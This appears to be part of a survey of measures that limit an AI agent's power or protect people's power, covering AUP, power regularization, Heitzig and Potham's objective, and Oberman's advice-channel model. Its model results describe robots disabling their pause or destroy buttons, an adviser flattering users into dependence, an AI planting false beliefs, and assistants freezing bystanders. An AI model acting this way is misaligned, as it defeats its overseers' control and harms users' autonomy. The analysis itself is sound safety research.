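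In a further test, five judges scored 32 answers by a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems. The answer with the highest mean score was correct for 10% of the problems, and the answer that the best single judge scored highest was correct for 7.5%. This difference could be due to chance, but the mean beat the average single judge by a small, statistically significant margin. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean.

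Afrin and Shihab also show how a longer search can use up the advantage of an ensemble. Their bound on how far the winner's expected score can exceed its true quality, apart from errors that affect every answer equally, is

√(2v log K)

where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error and K is the number of answers the system can choose from. Five judges with ρ = 0.5 have 60% of the error variance of one judge. If v falls in the same proportion, increasing K from 32 to about 320 brings the bound back to where it was with one judge. The fall in v is permanent, but a capable agent can keep making K larger.

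The judges' scores also cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may be 3 points too generous. Likewise, if five measures of power hardly change, the plan may be harmless, or all five may fail to detect the harm. Their agreement is good evidence only if the designer has some other reason to think that their errors differ.

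### Looking for measures that fail differently

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers work out what could make every copy fail at once and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on separate designs to fail in different ways. A designer of impact penalties could do the same by asking what all the measures have in common.

In AUP, the agent evaluates all thirty auxiliary goals with the same model of its environment, compares them with the same no-op, and measures only what it could achieve itself. A helper that ignores the agent's orders can therefore affect all thirty measurements in the same way. Adding goals places more constraints on the helper's design, but the measurements still leave out the helper's own abilities.

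With a baseline of inaction from the start, Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of physical variables would detect a helper that AUP misses. Using the two measures together therefore covers a case that adding auxiliary goals to AUP would not. With the stepwise baseline, a helper defeats both measures. Two measures that look very different can fail together because they share a design choice, such as the baseline.

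Empowerment and attainable utility also have some different weaknesses. The button that cuts the power to a million houses hardly affects empowerment, but it would greatly increase a penalty that also included an auxiliary goal involving a blackout. The combined penalty would still produce empowerment's false alarms, such as the one caused by the clerk's notes.

Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting an error shared by all the judges requires either evidence from outside the group or further assumptions about how the errors arise. For mathematics problems, the outside evidence can be the correct answers. For a robot in a factory, the owner can send someone to check whether it has built anything, opened any accounts or locked any doors. An inspection can also miss things, and it comes too late if the robot has already caused an irreversible catastrophe. But if the inspector finds a second robot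 in the yard, the owner has evidence that comparing the measures with one another could not have provided.

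## Limiting the AI's power and protecting people's power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's, and the two don't always change together.

Suppose the factory robot fits the paint shop with a lock that only the robot's radio signal can open. The robot can enter as quickly as before, so AUP's penalty is zero, but the night shift has lost access to a room. Now suppose the robot spends a step freeing a jammed door, which gives both the robot and the night shift access to a fourth room. AUP penalises the robot for its gain, although everyone in the factory would welcome the change.

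A designer could avoid both errors by measuring the effect on people directly, for example by measuring how much power the AI has over them or how much power they have to achieve their own goals.

### Power over another agent

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as the difference between two expected returns:

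power of j over i = (i's return if everyone behaves as usual) − (i's return if j spends one step doing whatever hurts i most)

If a worker expects to earn 10 from a job, and the robot could reduce that to 4 with one hostile action, the robot's power over the worker is 6. If every action the robot could take would reduce the worker's earnings by the same amount, its power is 0, because its choice doesn't affect what the worker earns. This measure is closer to the political sense of power over other people than AUP or empowerment is.

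Each agent then maximises its task return minus λ times the power its partner has over it, summed over every step. (With several partners, Li and Dennis take the average.) The agents keep their own abilities but arrange their work so that they depend less on one another.

A one-step game illustrates the trade-off. An agent can take a risky action that earns 3, which its partner can reduce to 0, or a safe action that earns 2 whatever the partner does. The risky action is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe action is worth 2, so the agent chooses the safe action if λ is above 1/3.

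The penalty has to apply in every state, including those the agents reach only after one of them misbehaves. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had just turned hostile would stop guarding against that partner, because the definition allows for only one hostile step.

Li and Dennis prove that any finite game has an equilibrium in which every agent makes this trade-off optimally. They also relate the objective to a game in which an adversary takes over a partner for one step with a probability set by λ. Their first training algorithm, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), copies that game by replacing the partner's action with a hostile one with probability λ at each step. Their second, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates the partner's power at every step and subtracts it from the reward. PRIM needs a resettable simulator so that it can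 try the hostile action and then go back.

They tested both algorithms in a grid world based on the cooking game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one in the middle. A soup needs three of the same ingredient, and the cooks can't remove ingredients from a pot, so one tomato ruins an onion soup. In the time allowed, the pair can make nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot, or eight if both use their private pots.

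With λ = 0.25, PRIM reduced the task reward by about 10% (94, against 105 for agents with no penalty) and the cooks' combined power over each other by about 61%. SBPR reduced the reward by the same amount and power by about 55%.

In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a loss of 100,000, and λ was 0.0001. PRIM again earned 94, and the power over each cook averaged less than 140. SBPR earned 105 but left the cooks exposed to the explosion in most runs, and the power over them averaged about 297,000 and 78,000. A hostile action with a probability of one in 10,000 seldom appears in SBPR's training data, whereas PRIM considers one at every step. This difference matters because rare disasters are the main reason for wanting such a penalty.

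Using this measure to protect people would be harder. The cooks shared a known reward, but a designer who wanted to limit an AI's power over the night shift would need a reward function for them. The measure also counts a helper's ability to stop helping as power, which could discourage people from relying on a useful assistant. Because it covers only a single hostile step, it could miss a plan in which the AI does a little damage at each of a hundred steps.

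### Counting the goals a person can attain

A measure of people's power needs a set of possible goals, but it needn't identify which goal a person actually has. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an AI should work to increase such a measure. They revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), deriving most of the formulas from stated requirements, such as that an unattainable goal should add nothing to the measure.

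A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. Let p(g) be the person's chance of attaining goal g, discounted for delay. It is 1 if the person has already attained g, and otherwise it is the discount factor γ times the average of p(g) over the possible next states. The AI calculates this average from its own policy and a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including the person's mistakes, whereas attainable utility assumes optimal behaviour.

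The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ (Σ over g of p(g)²)

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because W then has a range symmetric around zero, from −log₂ k to log₂ k, when the possible outcomes fall into k goals.

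Suppose a person replaces the robot at the junction, each of the k rooms is one goal, and the person never misses a door. Ignoring the discount for one step, every p(g) is 1, so W = log₂ k, the same as empowerment. If the person goes through the intended door with probability 0.8, as the robot with faulty steering did, three doors give W = log₂ (3 × 0.64) = 0.94 bits. Empowerment was lower, at 0.66 bits, but both measures rank these three doors below two doors that the person never misses, which give 1 bit.

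Heitzig and Potham then combine the power of everyone affected:

A = −log₂ (Σ over people of 2^(−ξW))

where ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of attainable goals, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power. Suppose the robot works with a day worker who can reach eight rooms and a night worker who can reach two.

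| What the robot does | Day worker's rooms | Night worker's rooms | Aggregate power A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Opens eight rooms for the day worker | 16 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Opens two rooms for the night worker | 8 | 4 | 1.42 |
| Opens 992 rooms for the day worker and shuts one to the night worker | 1,000 | 1 | −0.001 |

Two rooms for the night worker count for more than eight for the day worker. If the night worker loses the last choice, no number of rooms for the day worker can make up for it, because the night worker then adds 1 to the sum, and the whole sum was only 0.625 before.

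This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. Suppose three workers have two rooms each, so the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single room and gives the other two ten rooms each, the sum falls to 1.2, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that large gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 others, each starting with 1 bit, can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. That limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and three when ξ = 2. A factory with hundreds of workers would need a much higher ξ for the same guarantee.

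The last step combines power over time. In the simplest version, the AI adds up 2^(−A) for the present and every future step, discounts later steps, averages over chance events and takes −log₂ of the result. This favours steady power. For one person and two days, without discounting, four options on both days give a sum of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Eight options on one day and two on the other give 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, which is worse, although both total 4 bits. Two other parameters set how strongly the AI avoids uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future.

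The AI chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure of power to miss some aspects of it and don't want the AI to push the measure to an extreme.

### Correction, irreversible change and resources

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on an early version of this objective. A person in a small grid world stood behind a locked door. The robot was not told where the person wanted to go, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment is a proof of concept with one person and one obvious obstacle. Most of the paper's other predictions come from simple models or informal argument.

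In one model, a person gives a robot orders that it can't undo. Suppose the person gives the wrong order, or wrongly confirms or rejects one, 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89. If the robot asks for confirmation once, the chance rises to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because the person may fail to confirm a correct order and have to start again. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

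The results for shutdown are more troubling. In another model, a person has more power while the robot is active, and the robot decides whether its pause and destroy buttons work. Under most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently, but leaves the pause button working. It also disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it too often. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of baseline power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven.

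For large amounts of power, the amount of pausing a robot tolerates is roughly inversely proportional to the number of bits of power it believes it adds, so a robot that thinks it is twice as helpful will tolerate about half as much. The more a robot overestimates its usefulness, the more people need to be able to pause it, and the more reason it has to disable the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to divide resources equally between two people if power rises steadily with resources, or if each additional unit adds less power than the one before. It would choose an unequal split only if additional resources became much more valuable to someone who already had a lot. They also expect the robot to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone likely to use them. They expect it sometimes to give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make cooperation fail, because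 its honesty depends on whether honesty increases people's measured power.

### People the AI is not helping

An AI that increases one person's power can easily reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 grid worlds that contain a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they arrive. Boxes and walls block some routes, and the assistant can move the boxes.

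The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither received a reward for helping the bystander. They then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with each trained assistant and with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with the random one.

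| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal square or built a narrow passage and waited in it. Results for the two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when calculating the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop the bystander from moving.

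Yang and colleagues' definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose effects went either way by chance might show a drop in about half the layouts. The 96% is therefore much stronger evidence than the figures near 50%. The percentages also depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not have reduced the bystander's empowerment.

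As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this in 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly.

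A plain sum of people's power also allows the assistant to sacrifice one person for another. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 and the bystander from 1 to 0, the sum rises from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, with ξ = 1, would fall. But any such remedy requires the assistant to notice the bystander and know which actions the bystander can take, which is difficult if the assistant affects people it never meets.

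### People who follow the AI's advice

An AI can reduce people's power even if it only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser on a fraction ε of occasions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. For example, a driver might check the suggested route at first, but a year later follow every turn without being able to reconstruct the route. Each message that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the person, raises ε by a fraction η of the gap between ε and 1.

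Oberman defines the person's power as the highest value they can guarantee by their choice of plan, whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done, relying on it more never increases this guarantee and usually reduces it. In Oberman's simplest example, someone who follows the adviser 40% of the time can guarantee only 60% of what they could have achieved alone.

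The adviser in this model is rewarded for the person's approval, not for power, but people who already rely on it approve of its answers more. Suppose a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises ε from 0 to 0.01, and each later round then brings 0.01 more approval. With γ = 0.95, the discounted later gains total 0.097 in a conversation of 15 rounds and 0.102 in one of 16. The adviser's best policy is therefore to answer plainly in the shorter conversation and start building reliance in the longer one.

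If the conversation never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser keeps building reliance until ε is at least 0.47. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.90. The reward for each answer is the same in every case, so a test on short conversations could reveal no problem with an adviser that would make people dependent over a year.

Checking at the start that the adviser has little influence therefore gives no lasting protection. A cap on ε, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive to build it. Neither measure reverses decisions the person has already made on bad advice, and both limit good advice. The general bound is also loose. At γ = 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%.

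Oberman deliberately keeps the model simple. The person either obeys the adviser or ignores it, and never uses the advice to form a better plan. The person's values and unaided skills also stay the same, although both might change in reality. The numbers illustrate an incentive and don't estimate how dependent real users become.

Oberman's definition of power nevertheless exposes a weakness in Heitzig and Potham's measure, which calculates a person's chances of achieving their goals under the policy the AI is expected to follow. Suppose the night shift can no longer run the factory alone, but a reliable robot does whatever they ask. Their measured power is high, but it would be low if the calculation assumed the worst about the robot. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan for a small chance that it will stop working or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep them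 able to manage without it.

### What each approach has to know

To penalise its own power, an AI needs auxiliary goals, a baseline and a way to estimate its own prospects, but it doesn't have to recognise humans. To promote people's power, it has to know who counts as a person, what they might want, how they behave and how its own actions affect them. Heitzig and Potham don't require the AI to know anyone's current goal, which removes one common source of error, but the other requirements are substantial.

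The list of possible goals can distort the result. If the loading bay is one goal but every colour the paint shop could produce is a separate goal, access to the paint shop will seem far more valuable. Treating every state as a goal avoids writing a list, but brings back a fault of empowerment. The control panel whose seven switches affected nothing a person cared about would again score highly.

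Errors about human behaviour matter too. In Heitzig and Potham's model of choice, people make more mistakes as a menu grows, and the best menu length depends on how good they are at choosing. At one level of skill, the AI offers about 19 options, but it offers only about six if it underestimates that skill by a third. It would then withhold choices that people could handle, and its measure would count this as making them more powerful.

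The two approaches also fail differently. When a penalty overlooks a kind of harm, the agent will cause that harm only if doing so helps with its task or lowers the penalty elsewhere. An AI whose objective is to increase people's power will act on its mistakes even without a task, and it has no natural stopping point, which is far from the original aim of keeping an agent's effects small. However, a heavily penalised robot would leave the jammed door shut and the night worker with two rooms, and this would count as success under its objective.

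Heitzig and Potham's objective places no limit on the AI's own power. In one of their examples, a robot does research and shares all its findings, but only the robot can understand some of them. People gain a little power and the robot gains much more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people really do gain. It could be a problem because people's gains then depend on the robot's continued cooperation, and the pause-button model shows that such a robot may refuse to be paused.

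A designer could instead use people's power as a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule under which an AI pursuing some other task may take an action only if it isn't expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. This rule would forbid the radio lock and allow the robot to open the jammed door. Adding a penalty on the AI's own gains in power would also discourage the robot from gaining so much more than people from its research. But the penalty would again discourage it from opening the jammed door, and in some situations no available action might satisfy the rule. Both calculations would also use the AI's model of the world, so if the AI failed to foresee that the night shift would come to depend on it, neither would include the resulting loss.
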